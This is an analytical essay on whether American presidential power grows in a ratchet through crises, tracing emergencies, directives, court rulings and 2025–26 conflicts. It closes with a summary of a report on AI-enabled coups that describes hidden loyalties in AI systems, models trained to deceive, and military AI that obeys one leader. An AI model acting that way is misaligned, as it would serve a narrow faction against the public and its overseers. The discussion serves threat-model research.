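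In a 2008 review of Posner and Vermeule's book on terrorism, David Cole, a law professor and civil liberties lawyer, argued that judges had good reason to scrutinize the executive's actions because past governments had overreacted to emergencies in predictable ways, often at the expense of foreigners and dissenters with little political influence. Cole's argument is the stronger one because it applies whether or not the powers last. A year of wrongful detention is a serious harm even if the government gives up the power afterwards.

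Cole's earlier work fits poorly with the idea of a ratchet. In 2003 he argued that courts often fail to protect people during a crisis but rule more boldly once it has passed, and that these later rulings limit the government in the next crisis. During the First World War, the government imprisoned people for speaking against the draft, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The Court later protected such speech, and the government brought no comparable prosecutions of people who spoke against the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

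Judges have also stopped emergency laws from continuing indefinitely, a practice Vermeule calls "ex post sunsetting" in *Holmes on emergencies*. In 1921 the Supreme Court upheld rent control in Washington because of the wartime housing shortage. Three years later Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that such a law could not outlast the emergency that justified it, and the Court sent a case back to the lower court to find out whether the shortage had ended.

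Posner and Vermeule were right that some powers fall after a crisis and stay down. But a president can lose the power to jail critics while gaining the power to monitor millions of phone calls, and a single index of presidential power would show neither change. The ratchet theory is most convincing for agencies, armed forces and statutes, because they continue by default, and least convincing for individual rights, because a later court can reject what an earlier one allowed.

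### Growth that needs no crisis

Technology can strengthen presidents. A nuclear missile can cross the world in about half an hour, leaving Congress no time to debate a response. Radio and television let presidents speak to the whole country without going through party leaders or newspapers. The population almost tripled between 1900 and 1980, and a national economy gave federal agencies far more to regulate.

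These causes are hard to separate from emergencies. The United States built the first nuclear weapons in a crash programme during the Second World War, and it built thousands more because of the Cold War. Technology also helps people who check presidential power, such as the amateurs who traced the CIA's aircraft over the internet. Still, if technology and population are the main causes, presidential power can rise in a peaceful and prosperous decade. Expiry dates on emergency laws would then do little to slow it, and there would be no armistice or recovery after which Congress might ask for its powers back.

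Federal spending gives some support to this explanation. Since 1800, spending appears to have ratcheted upwards after the Civil War, both world wars and the Depression. After allowing for war-related costs and for each year's budget depending heavily on the last, only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression remain clear. Both occurred around the time of a lasting increase in the underlying growth rate of spending early in the twentieth century. The crises may have caused that increase or merely coincided with it.

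In his essay for the Independent Institute, Higgs replies that economists keep testing the wrong thing. Spending is easy to measure, but his theory is also about the range of what government may do and what people expect of it. This criticism of the tests is fair, but it also makes his theory difficult to refute, since defenders can always tell a critic who finds no ratchet in the budget to look at beliefs.

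Some supporters of the ratchet theory have made the distinction between crisis and calm less clear. Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, builds on Higgs by asking how interests and ideas within politics shape a government's response to crises. In this account, people who stand to gain from a crisis can help produce the sense of one and then entrench what they won during it. This is realistic, particularly for a president who can declare an emergency by signing a document. But if political actors help decide what counts as a crisis, researchers can no longer treat crises as outside events when they compare the years before and after them.

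### Emergencies that do not end

Declared emergencies seem a likely place to find a ratchet. In the 1970s, a Senate committee found 470 provisions of federal law that gave presidents extraordinary powers in an emergency, according to Bunk, a history website. Four obsolete emergency proclamations were still in effect: Franklin Roosevelt's from the 1933 banking crisis, Truman's from the Korean War, and two of Nixon's, over a postal strike and the balance of payments.

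In the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress ended the powers based on those four emergencies and created a new process for declaring emergencies. By late 2018 about thirty emergencies were in force under the new law. By 2025 presidents had declared more than eighty, and more than forty were still in force. The Cato Institute notes that the oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency.

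Each of these emergencies fits the ratchet pattern, because ending one takes a decision that presidents rarely make and Congress can hardly force. But the total has grown fairly steadily instead of rising and falling with national crises. Presidents declare new emergencies in ordinary years faster than old ones end. Most of the declarations let presidents freeze the assets of foreign governments, officials or armed groups, and most Americans have never heard of them.

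The count doesn't measure how much each emergency allows a president to do. Sanctions on a few foreign officials count as one emergency, and so did Trump's 2019 declaration that he needed military funds for a border wall. A court can also narrow the powers without changing the number, as the Supreme Court did in 2026 when it ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs. The difference between the committee's 470 provisions and the 120 or so emergency powers that scholars count today doesn't show that presidents have lost most of them, because the committee counted far more kinds of law.

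### Fewer orders, more directives

Executive orders are the best-known form of unilateral action, and their number fell for most of the period since 1946. The political scientist Jon Rogowski thinks this decline is misleading, because presidents can give the same instruction under another name. He notes in the Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* (2023) that the Congressional Research Service has identified more than two dozen kinds of directive. For instance, the policy that protected people from deportation if they were brought to the country illegally as children began in 2012 with a memorandum, so a list of executive orders would leave it out.

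Rogowski and Aaron Kaufman collected about 34,000 directives from 1946 to 2020, or around 450 a year, including orders, proclamations, memoranda and agreements with other countries. Over those decades, executive orders and proclamations became less common, while memoranda and similar documents became more common. The less visible kinds also made up a growing share of the significant directives. Rogowski and Kaufman judged about a fifth of all the directives significant, or some 90 a year. Christenson and Kriner counted about a dozen a year, largely because they required newspaper coverage.

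Counting memoranda as well as executive orders also changes how much Congress appears to restrain the president. When the opposing party controls Congress, presidents issue fewer of their important directives as executive orders and more as memoranda. A researcher who counts only the orders may conclude that Congress has made the president more cautious. Rogowski and Kaufman found no overall reduction in important directives under divided government, and possibly an increase.

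Rogowski's longer series, which goes back about 130 to 150 years, is the most useful part of that work for assessing the ratchet. The rate of directives rose sharply under Theodore Roosevelt, William Howard Taft and Woodrow Wilson. It fell slightly in the 1920s, then stayed fairly level until the 1990s, when it rose under George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton. It began rising again around 2016 or 2017 and reached the highest level in American history. Executive orders have since recovered too. Trump signed 220 in his first term, and the Pew Research Center reports that he has already signed more than that in his second.

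These increases mostly began in peacetime. The level appears to have risen in steps that had little to do with emergencies. It did not rise permanently with the Depression, the Second World War or the attacks of September 2001, although the ratchet predicts that it would. Of the three patterns, an uneven upward trend fits best, and the dip of the 1920s is the only clear sign of a cycle.

But the number of directives may be a poor measure of power in the years that matter most. Roosevelt's order that led to the internment of Japanese Americans counts the same as a minor change to a contracting rule. Presidents also use many directives to undo each other's work, which raises the total each time the presidency changes parties, even though neither party's president gains lasting power. Rogowski finds that a large share of the directives from a new president's first days revoke a predecessor's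 policy or restore one that the predecessor had revoked.

### How strong the checks look to experts

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden measures how much legislatures and courts constrain the executive. It asks several experts on each country the same questions about every year, then combines their answers using a statistical model that adjusts for some experts being stricter than others. The index of legislative constraints covers whether the legislature questions officials, whether it would investigate them if they broke the law, and whether opposition parties can take part in that oversight. The index of judicial constraints covers whether the courts are independent and whether the executive obeys them and respects the constitution. Both indices run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean weaker constraints.

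In 2025 the American scores on both indices fell to their lowest levels in more than a hundred years, according to Pew's account of the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). The legislative score fell by about a third in that year alone. V-Dem's broader Liberal Democracy Index, which also covers elections and civil liberties, was 0.80 or higher for years before Trump first took office in 2017. In 2025 it was 0.57, the lowest since 1965.

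These figures fit the ratchet badly. If each crisis had permanently weakened Congress and the courts, the scores should have fallen in steps after the Depression, the Second World War and September 2001. Instead, the experts rated both as weaker checks in 2025 than in any of the previous hundred years, including those when Roosevelt and Nixon were at the height of their power. The sudden drop does not look like a steady trend either. It could be the low point of a cycle, but only if the checks recover, which they have not yet done.

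The indices measure how actively the checks are used, not how much a president could do if they failed. A Congress that holds vigorous hearings scores well even if the president commands an enormous army. The presidency that Schlesinger described could therefore grow for decades while the scores stayed high. The experts may also all dislike Trump, and a model that corrects for some experts being stricter than others cannot correct for a bias they share. The removal of inspectors general and Congress's failure to override vetoes are on record, so the direction of the change is hard to dispute, but its size is less certain.

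The next scores will be a better test. V-Dem rates elections only in years when they take place, so the American election scores did not change in 2025, as the V-Dem Institute explains. Its next report will be the first to include the November 2026 midterms. Any effect on the legislative score will come later, because the new Democratic majorities do not take their seats until January 2027. If they investigate the administration as actively as their votes allow, that score will probably rise, even if every statute, agency and emergency that the president now commands is still in place.

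## What the reversals undid and what they left in place

The table lists seventeen conflicts between presidents and the checks individually, whereas an index combines a year of conflict into a single number. For each episode, it shows whether the abuse had ended (a reversal) and whether anyone had cut the power behind it (a retrenchment) as of December 2026. "Abuse" is the critics' word, since presidents defended nearly all of these acts as lawful.

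| Episode | Did the abuse end? | Did anyone cut the power behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sedition Act, 1798 | Yes, when the law expired in 1801 | Eventually, as courts came to protect such speech |
| Palmer Raids, 1919–20 | Yes, within months | No |
| Japanese American internment, 1942–46 | Only towards the end of the war | Partly, by a law of 1971 |
| Steel seizure, 1952 | Yes, within two months | Yes |
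| COINTELPRO, 1956–71 | Yes, after 15 years | Partly, by guidelines the Justice Department could rewrite |
| Watergate, 1972–74 | Yes | Partly, by laws that later lapsed or weakened |
| Vietnam and Cambodia | Yes, after years of fighting | Mostly on paper |
| Nixon's impoundments | Mostly | Yes, though the limit is now in doubt |
| Detention without judicial review after 2001 | Partly | No, detention gained a firmer legal basis |
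| Bush's military commissions | Yes, in their original form | No, Congress authorised new ones |
| Warrantless wiretapping, 2001–07 | Yes, after five years | No, Congress legalised much of it |
| Emergency tariffs, 2025–26 | Yes, after about a year | Partly, under one statute of several |
| Withheld foreign aid, 2025 | No | No |
| Dismissal of inspectors general, 2025 | No | No |
| National Guard in three cities, 2025 | Yes | Partly, under one statute of several |
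| War with Iran, 2026 | Not through Congress or the courts | No |
| Interference in the 2026 elections | Yes, before the vote | Courts rejected the power he claimed, but his emergency powers remain |

The abuse ended, at least in part, in fourteen of the seventeen cases. In seven of the seventeen, nobody cut back the power that had been abused, and most of the cuts in the other ten were partial or came much later. These counts depend on how some difficult cases are classified, and any list of known abuses makes the checks look more effective than they were, because it omits abuses that were never discovered. Still, reclassifying a few cases would not close the gap between how often the abuse ended and how often the power was cut back.

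The older episodes ended in different ways. Congress passed the Sedition Act, which punished "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, in the summer of 1798. It expired in 1801, and Thomas Jefferson pardoned the people convicted under it. Congress passed the Alien Enemies Act that same summer but gave it no expiry date, and Trump used it in 2025 to deport Venezuelans.

In the Palmer Raids, the Justice Department arrested thousands of suspected radicals, many without warrants. Louis Post, the acting head of the Labor Department, cancelled more than a thousand deportations, but Congress kept the law that had allowed them. Franklin Roosevelt's order of February 1942 sent about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, to camps. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld their removal from the West Coast. Congress finally forbade the government to detain citizens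 without an act of Congress in 1971.

The checks worked most clearly against the steel seizure. Truman returned the mills as soon as he lost the case. Justice Robert Jackson argued in a concurring opinion that presidential power is at its lowest when a president defies the will of Congress, and his opinion became the standard test for later cases. COINTELPRO, a secret FBI programme to spy on and sabotage political groups, including civil rights organisations, ended after burglars stole files from an FBI office in 1971 and sent them to reporters. The limits that followed were guidelines issued by the attorney general, which later attorneys general relaxed.

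### Watergate, Vietnam and the laws that followed

Watergate is the best evidence that the checks work. In October 1973 Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor who was demanding his tapes. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. Public anger forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, who won the tapes in a unanimous Supreme Court ruling the following July. Nixon resigned two weeks later. Prosecutors convicted dozens of people, including Nixon's former attorney general and chief of staff. Nixon never stood trial, because Gerald Ford pardoned him within a month.

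Congress acted much more slowly on Vietnam. It cut off money for combat anywhere in Indochina from August 1973, about eight years after Lyndon Johnson sent large numbers of ground troops and after Nixon had brought the last of them home. The cut-off did stop the bombing of Cambodia, and it showed that Congress could end a war when it chose to, a point that supporters of both readings often make.

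Over the next five years Congress tried to cut the powers themselves. The War Powers Resolution was meant to make presidents ask Congress before they used force. Truman had not asked before fighting in Korea. *Presidents and War Powers*, Lawfare's review of a book by Beschloss, says this was deliberate, partly because he thought the Cold War required a president who could use force freely. The Resolution's 60-day limit starts when a president reports hostilities under one particular clause. Presidents have since sent Congress well over a hundred reports, and only one cited that clause. Ford sent it in 1975, after the rescue of an American ship's crew from Cambodian forces was already over. Other presidents have written that they were reporting "consistent with" the Resolution, which avoids conceding that it binds them.

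Congress had also given itself a legislative veto, a vote of both chambers that could bring the troops home without the president's signature. The Supreme Court undid it in 1983 with *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, an immigration judge let him remain, and the House used a similar power to overrule the judge. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White pointed out in his dissent that the ruling would also invalidate nearly 200 other legislative veto provisions.

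*Chadha* took away Congress's power to end an emergency by simple-majority vote under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Congress had not used that power before the ruling. The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, but neither chamber held such a vote in the Act's first four decades. *Chadha* therefore only partly explains why Congress left emergencies in place.

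The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 fared better. A president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress, and may hold the money for 45 days of its session while it decides. If Congress does nothing, the president must spend it. In this case, the loss of the legislative veto weakened the president. The Act originally let presidents delay spending too, unless either chamber objected. After *Chadha* invalidated such vetoes, an appeals court decided in 1987 that Congress would never have allowed the delays without one, and struck down the power to delay as well.

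Presidents mostly obeyed the Act for four decades. In 2019, however, Trump held back military aid for Ukraine, and Congress's auditors found that he had broken the law. The House impeached him over his dealings with Ukraine, and the Senate acquitted him. But the Act's enforcement was hardly ever tested. The comptroller general can sue under the Act for the release of money, but has done so only once, in 1975.

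Three other reforms relied on people outside the president's immediate circle. One was a special court that Congress created in 1978 to approve wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. The court sits in secret and normally hears only from the government, and in its first two decades it approved almost every application. Critics call it a rubber stamp. Justice Department lawyers reply that they brought only strong applications because they knew judges would read them. Both could be right, but either way the court can review only what the government brings to it.

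Congress set up inspectors general across the government in the same year. Presidents could dismiss them but had to tell Congress why. When Ronald Reagan took office, he dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited, then rehired several after protests. Congress later required 30 days' notice, and in 2022 it also required detailed reasons for each dismissal.

The independent counsel, also created in 1978, was the strongest of these reforms and the only one that Congress abandoned outright. Since 1999, investigations of presidents have gone to special counsels, whom the attorney general appoints and can dismiss under Justice Department regulations. These prosecutors therefore have about as much protection from dismissal as they had in 1973, when Nixon had to find an official willing to fire the Watergate special prosecutor.

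### Detention, commissions and surveillance after 2001

In 2001 Afghan allies of the United States captured Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, and the U.S. government held him in navy prisons without charge. It argued that judges should accept a short statement from a Defense Department official as proof that he was an enemy fighter. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a state of war "is not a blank check for the President", and that a citizen must have a fair chance to dispute the government's account before a neutral decision-maker.

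The same opinion sided with the government on whether Congress had authorised Hamdi's detention. A 1971 law, passed with the wartime camps in mind, barred detaining citizens without an act of Congress and seemed to protect him. O'Connor, writing for four justices, held that the 2001 authorisation to use force was such an act, although it does not mention detention. Antonin Scalia, who had wanted the president to control every prosecutor, disagreed. He thought the president had to charge a citizen like Hamdi with a crime or release him, unless Congress suspended habeas corpus. The government never charged Hamdi, and sent him to Saudi Arabia that October after he agreed to give up his citizenship.

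In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled five to three against the military commissions that George W. Bush had created by order to try prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. The commissions could exclude a defendant from parts of his trial. The Court held that they broke military law and the Geneva Conventions, and that Bush needed Congress's permission to depart from the usual rules. He asked for it, and Congress agreed in less than four months. The new law authorised commissions and also barred foreign prisoners from challenging their detention in ordinary courts. Two years later, in *Boumediene v. Bush*, five justices struck down that bar because the prisoners had a constitutional right to habeas corpus.

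*Boumediene* was harder to undo than *Hamdan*. In *Hamdan*, the Court ruled that no law allowed what Bush had done, so a friendly Congress could pass one. The Court based *Boumediene* on the Constitution, so ordinary legislation could not override it. But the ruling guaranteed detainees only a hearing, and the government still won many of those hearings. Guantánamo has held nearly 800 men, and fifteen were still there in January 2025. Most of the others left because Bush and Barack Obama decided to transfer them, and no ruling prevents a later president from detaining people on the same legal basis.

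In October 2001 Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept international calls and emails of people in the United States without the special court's approval. The New York Times revealed the wiretapping programme in December 2005, after holding the story for a year at the administration's request. A judge in Detroit ruled the programme illegal, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had listened to them. In January 2007 the administration placed the programme under the special court. In 2008 Congress allowed the agency to target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, even when they were talking to Americans, and gave the telephone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits.

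It is fair to describe this as the system working. Schlesinger complained that presidents took power without asking, and here Congress eventually debated, limited and granted the power. But Bush broke with the 1978 law before he got a new one, and nobody who ran the programme faced prosecution, so the record gives later presidents little reason to ask first.

The period's clearest cutback in executive power also came in surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved the collection for years. After an appeals court held that the Patriot Act did not permit it, Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Congress renewed the powers over foreigners' communications, which Snowden had also exposed, in 2018 and 2024.

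The 2001 authorisation to use force is still law, though most of the people it was aimed at are gone. Obama used it from 2014 against the Islamic State, which had split from al-Qaeda and was fighting al-Qaeda. Congress can take back such grants, as it did in December 2025 when it repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war with Iraq. The repeal was part of a defence bill that Trump signed, and it left the 2001 authorisation in place. It did little to constrain Trump, who attacked Iran about ten weeks later without authorisation from Congress.

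### Tariffs struck down and rebuilt

The biggest defeat of Trump's second term was over tariffs, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. In 2025 he declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, and taxed imports from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. No president had used that law to impose a tariff before. It seemed to let him set any rate he chose. That April he raised one of his tariffs on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent, and to 125 per cent the next day.

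Small businesses and twelve states sued. In February 2026, six justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. In a concurring opinion, Neil Gorsuch made the argument about the veto that he would repeat in *Slaughter*. He warned that unless judges demanded clear permission from Congress for powers this large, the result would be "the continual and permanent accretion of power in the hands of one man".

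The ruling had immediate effects. The government had to refund importers, and monthly revenue from import taxes fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April (Wiseman, 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*).

Trump immediately turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 to replace the tariffs. That section allows a temporary tariff to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits, but no president had used it for tariffs either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026), the government's own lawyers had told an appeals court during the lawsuit that Section 122 had no obvious application to trade deficits. The new tariff could last only 150 days without Congress, so the administration used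 the time to prepare a more durable replacement.

It chose Section 301 of the same Act, which covers unfair trade practices. On 24 July, the day the temporary tariffs expired, it announced new ones on more than 80 countries, citing the American ban on goods made with forced labour. The Tax Policy Center's *Uncertainty Likely To Continue After New Section 301 Tariffs* estimated that they would raise about half as much as the tariffs the Court had struck down. On 25 November the administration proposed further tariffs over industrial overproduction. These range from 15 to 35 per cent and could cover about three-fifths of imports, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026).

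If the proposed duties take effect, the average tariff will be almost exactly what it was before the ruling against Trump. *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망* (정, 2026), a Korean news article, reports Yale Budget Lab figures of 13.8 per cent just before the ruling, 11.2 per cent now, and 13.9 per cent with the proposed duties. The average was 2.5 per cent when Trump returned to office. The article also cites an estimate that all the replacement tariffs together would recover about 80 per cent of the lost revenue.

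The ruling was a narrow retrenchment. It left presidents most of the tax but removed a threat they could use at will, a loss that the average tariff rate doesn't show. Neither Trump nor his successors can now use the emergency law to more than triple a tariff in two days out of annoyance with a negotiation. Under Section 301, the administration must investigate, make a finding about each country's conduct, and ask affected industries for their views. The hearing on the November proposals is set for late January, so the duties will probably not start before February or March.

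Congress and voters have better reason than the courts to object to the tax. About two-thirds of voters said in an Associated Press survey at the midterms that Trump's policies had made the economy worse. Trump is in his final term, and losing the election over tariffs was not enough to make him drop them. He announced the new ones three weeks later. Democrats will control both chambers in January, but Marketplace notes that some of them support tariffs on China and that Trump can veto any repeal.

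### Withheld money, dismissed watchdogs and soldiers in cities

Trump had more success with money that Congress had ordered him to spend. In late August 2025 he asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. Congress has 45 days to consider such a request, but the money would expire sooner, when the financial year ended on 30 September. Congress's auditors had already called this manoeuvre, known as a pocket rescission, illegal. A judge ordered the government to spend the money, and aid groups that depended on it seemed to have the kind of injury that courts require for a lawsuit.

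On 26 September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion, over three dissents. The majority thought the Impoundment Control Act, which Congress had passed to stop impoundment, probably barred the aid groups' suit because it gave the job of suing to the comptroller general. The order was preliminary, but the money expired four days later. Lower courts released money in other disputes, so the outcome depends a good deal on who sues and under which law.

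This is why the post of comptroller general matters so much. The comptroller general's office found several violations of the Act in 2025 and did not sue over them that year. Goldsmith warned in Executive Functions that Eric Ueland, Trump's nominee for the post, could "hamstring" the office. Ueland's boss oversaw the withholding. If the Senate has not voted on Ueland by January, the new Democratic majority will be able to reject him.

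Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general by email in his first week back in office, without the notice or detailed reasons that the law requires. Eight sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had plainly broken the law. She declined to reinstate them because he could give Congress 30 days' notice and dismiss them all again. Her reasoning is hard to fault, but it means that the procedure Congress had strengthened twice could delay a determined president by only a month. Since *Slaughter*, a law giving inspectors general stronger protection would face a sceptical Supreme Court.

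Courts were more effective against the use of soldiers. In June 2025, during protests over immigration raids, Trump took control of the California National Guard against the governor's wishes and sent about 4,000 of its members and 700 marines to Los Angeles. He later tried to do the same in Portland and Chicago. A judge found that the troops in Los Angeles had illegally acted as police. Another judge, a Trump appointee, blocked the deployment in Portland.

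In the Chicago case, which reached the Supreme Court, Trump relied on a law that lets a president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces" to enforce federal law. On 23 December a majority read "regular forces" as the professional army, which meant that Trump probably had to show a situation in which the army could legally enforce federal law but was not enough. He had not shown this. Eight days later he announced that the Guard was leaving all three cities, but said it might return.

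The order was again preliminary, and it narrowed one statute. It did not affect Washington, where the president commands the Guard himself, or states whose governors agree to a deployment. It also left in place the Insurrection Act, which gives presidents the harsher power of using the regular military to put down disorder. Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, warned that the ruling might lead presidents to rely on the regular military more.

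### The vote to end the war with Iran

On 23 June 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a measure, already passed by the House, that directed Trump to end hostilities with Iran. It was the Senate's tenth attempt, according to ABC13 Houston's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution in a rebuke* (2026). Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reported that this was the first time both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces since the War Powers Resolution became law. That claim needs qualifying, because both chambers had passed measures against American involvement in Yemen in 2019 and against hostilities with Iran in 2020, but those went to Trump, who vetoed them.

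The June measure did not go to the president for his signature. Congress was using, for the first time in more than fifty years, the legislative veto it had created in 1973. The Court had stripped that veto of legal force in *Chadha* ten years after its creation, and the White House said the June measure had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

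The vote might still have had political weight, as Christenson and Kriner's experiments would suggest, but any effect was brief. By late July the fighting had escalated again, CBS News reported, and the Senate rejected further limits then and in September. The administration began the war on its own but, as ABC13 Houston noted, still needs Congress to pay for it. From January a Democratic majority in either chamber could refuse, though members who vote against funding a war have always had to answer the charge of abandoning the troops.

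### Why interference in the 2026 elections failed

Trump tried to change how the midterms worked, as Goldsmith and his co-author Bob Bauer had feared, but he failed. *Why the Trump Election Interference Strategy Failed* (Bauer 2026) starts with the Constitution, which gives the president no part in setting the rules for federal elections. The states set them unless Congress chooses to. Courts blocked Trump's orders to change the federal voter registration form and to have the Postal Service decide which election mail it would carry.

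His lawyers then presented the same claim as a matter of law enforcement. They argued that foreigners were voting illegally in huge numbers, so states had to check voters' eligibility the way the Justice Department wanted. The department also threatened election officials with prosecution. The evidence proved unreliable. In Nevada, the administration alleged that thousands of noncitizens were on the rolls, but the state's review found none. In California, the department had to admit that its list had a high rate of errors.

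By mid-October, at least 34 federal district court decisions had gone against the administration's efforts to interfere, according to a count that Bauer cites. Republican presidents had appointed twelve of the judges, including eight appointed by Trump. On 2 November, the day before the vote, the Supreme Court refused an emergency request in the California case within hours, without asking the other side for a reply. No justice publicly dissented.

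The third part of the explanation is that thousands of state and local officials run American elections. In *An Extraordinary Vindication of the Electoral Process* (Bauer and Goldsmith, 2026), Bauer stresses that officials in both Republican and Democratic states did their jobs as in any other year. Trump could not dismiss a county clerk in Arizona the way he could dismiss an inspector general or a trade commissioner who got in his way, and the clerk's employer had no reason to dismiss the clerk for him.

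Trump did not take the measures people feared most. He did not send soldiers or immigration agents to polling places. Nor did he seize ballots, which the administration had done in Georgia while investigating the 2020 election. Bauer can only speculate about why. Lawyers may have predicted another defeat in court, or polling may have shown that the public would not accept such measures after the immigration sweeps in Minnesota. Republicans in the states were also resisting. If fear of the courts or the voters held Trump back, the checks constrained him more than the rulings alone indicate. But he may have seen little point in acting, since Bauer and Goldsmith also note that the polls were forecasting a decisive Democratic win.

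That forecast was right, which made this an easier test than it might have been, because setting aside a few thousand ballots in one state could not have saved either chamber for the Republicans. Doing the same could decide a close presidential election, and the next president to consider it will still have the Insurrection Act, the emergency statutes and control of federal prosecutors.

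## AI-enabled power as a sudden seizure

Trump could not change how the 2026 elections worked without the cooperation of judges and local officials. A president who tried to stay in office by force would need even more people to cooperate, starting with the soldiers who received the orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation. They think a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try.

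### Why a coup needs so many people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt. According to the report, soldiers in those countries are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a coup as a contest over what soldiers believe about one another. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most try to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and government buildings and announce that the army has already joined them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, doubters conclude that resistance is hopeless, even if most of the army privately opposes the coup.

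A few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power because plotters need active help from only a small number of people, as long as many more stand aside. Afterwards, they also need the country to keep working. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually had to give up power because so much of society was unhappy with its rule.

AI could make both kinds of cooperation unnecessary. The report is about systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 the report described such systems as far beyond existing AI, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. It identifies three ways they would make a coup easier.

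First, an institution could replace its staff with AI systems that obey its leader. Leaders have to win and keep the loyalty of human employees, but developers can choose whose instructions an AI system puts first. The authors expect law and public scrutiny to discourage making AI systems obey one person. But a president could point out that the Constitution makes him commander in chief, and fear of a foreign rival could rush the decision. In one example, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without saying clearly which comes first when the two conflict.

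Second, an AI system could have a hidden loyalty, serving one person while appearing to serve everyone. The authors think a senior figure in an AI company is most likely to arrange this. The danger grows as AI systems take over building their successors, because fewer people would see how a new model was made. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their aims, but in 2025 the deception was still basic and easy to discover.

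The third danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If everyone had equally good AI, a plotter's opponents could use theirs to resist. But companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, few companies can afford to compete, and a government might merge the leading projects into one. A handful of executives or officials could then have AI that is better at strategy and hacking than anything available to the people who are supposed to supervise them. They could also use that advantage to get obedient systems into the army.

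### Company founders, generals and presidents

The report describes several routes to power, which differ in who could take them and how much warning there would be.

| Route | Who is most likely to try it | What it depends on | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering military AI to seize power | A head of state or senior officer | Weapons that put one person's orders above the law | Sudden, once the weapons are in service |
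| Using a hidden loyalty in military AI | The leader of an AI company | Inspectors who fail to find it | Sudden |
| Hacking military AI | Anyone with far better hacking tools than everyone else | Weapons that share the same weaknesses | Sudden |
| Building a private force | A company leader, or an official who controls procurement | Factories that need few workers | Secret, then sudden |
| A conventional military coup with AI's help | Senior officers | Convincing other officers that the coup has already won | Sudden |
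| An executive coup | An elected leader | Outmanoeuvring opponents and replacing officials who might refuse | Mostly gradual |

In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on their power one by one while working within the political system. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. It is hard to say exactly when it stopped being a democracy. Davidson thinks mature democracies have resisted military coups much better than executive coups.

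Company leaders would face obstacles that presidents would not. They would have to hide an AI's secret loyalty from employees, customers and auditors, perhaps for years. The armed forces would also use hundreds of different systems, and contractors would check the designs. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, added that anyone who had built an AI with a secret loyalty should worry that it had another one they didn't know about. Davidson was only partly persuaded, because companies may release models widely even if they haven't ruled that out.

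A president, by contrast, could act "in plain sight" and give a legal reason for each step. Davidson thinks current law might allow the government to build robots that simply obey the commander in chief, although he believes this would violate the Constitution's clear intention. A president's lawyers would probably also cite the broad account of executive power in *Slaughter*.

The gradual part of an executive coup can prepare for a sudden seizure of power. In Davidson's version, the president ignores more and more limits while the army automates. When a large protest comes, he orders the robots to clear the streets, which human soldiers might have refused to do. He may not need to kill many people, because everyone can now see that nobody can stop him.

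Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps with a probability of about 40 per cent each, which would give 16 per cent, and then wondered whether to add the company and presidential routes together. The estimate shows how seriously he takes the danger, but it is too rough to be a reliable measure of its size.

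### What a seizure would do to each check

A sudden AI-enabled seizure of power would first remove the check that soldiers and officials provide by refusing orders. Nixon lost two senior officials who refused to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, and similar refusals halted the CIA's interrogation programme. An AI system that put the president's orders first would not resign or ask for a legal opinion. The president would not have to automate the whole army. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed if a tenth of the military's AI systems were loyal to them and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for designers because doing nothing looks like the safe default.

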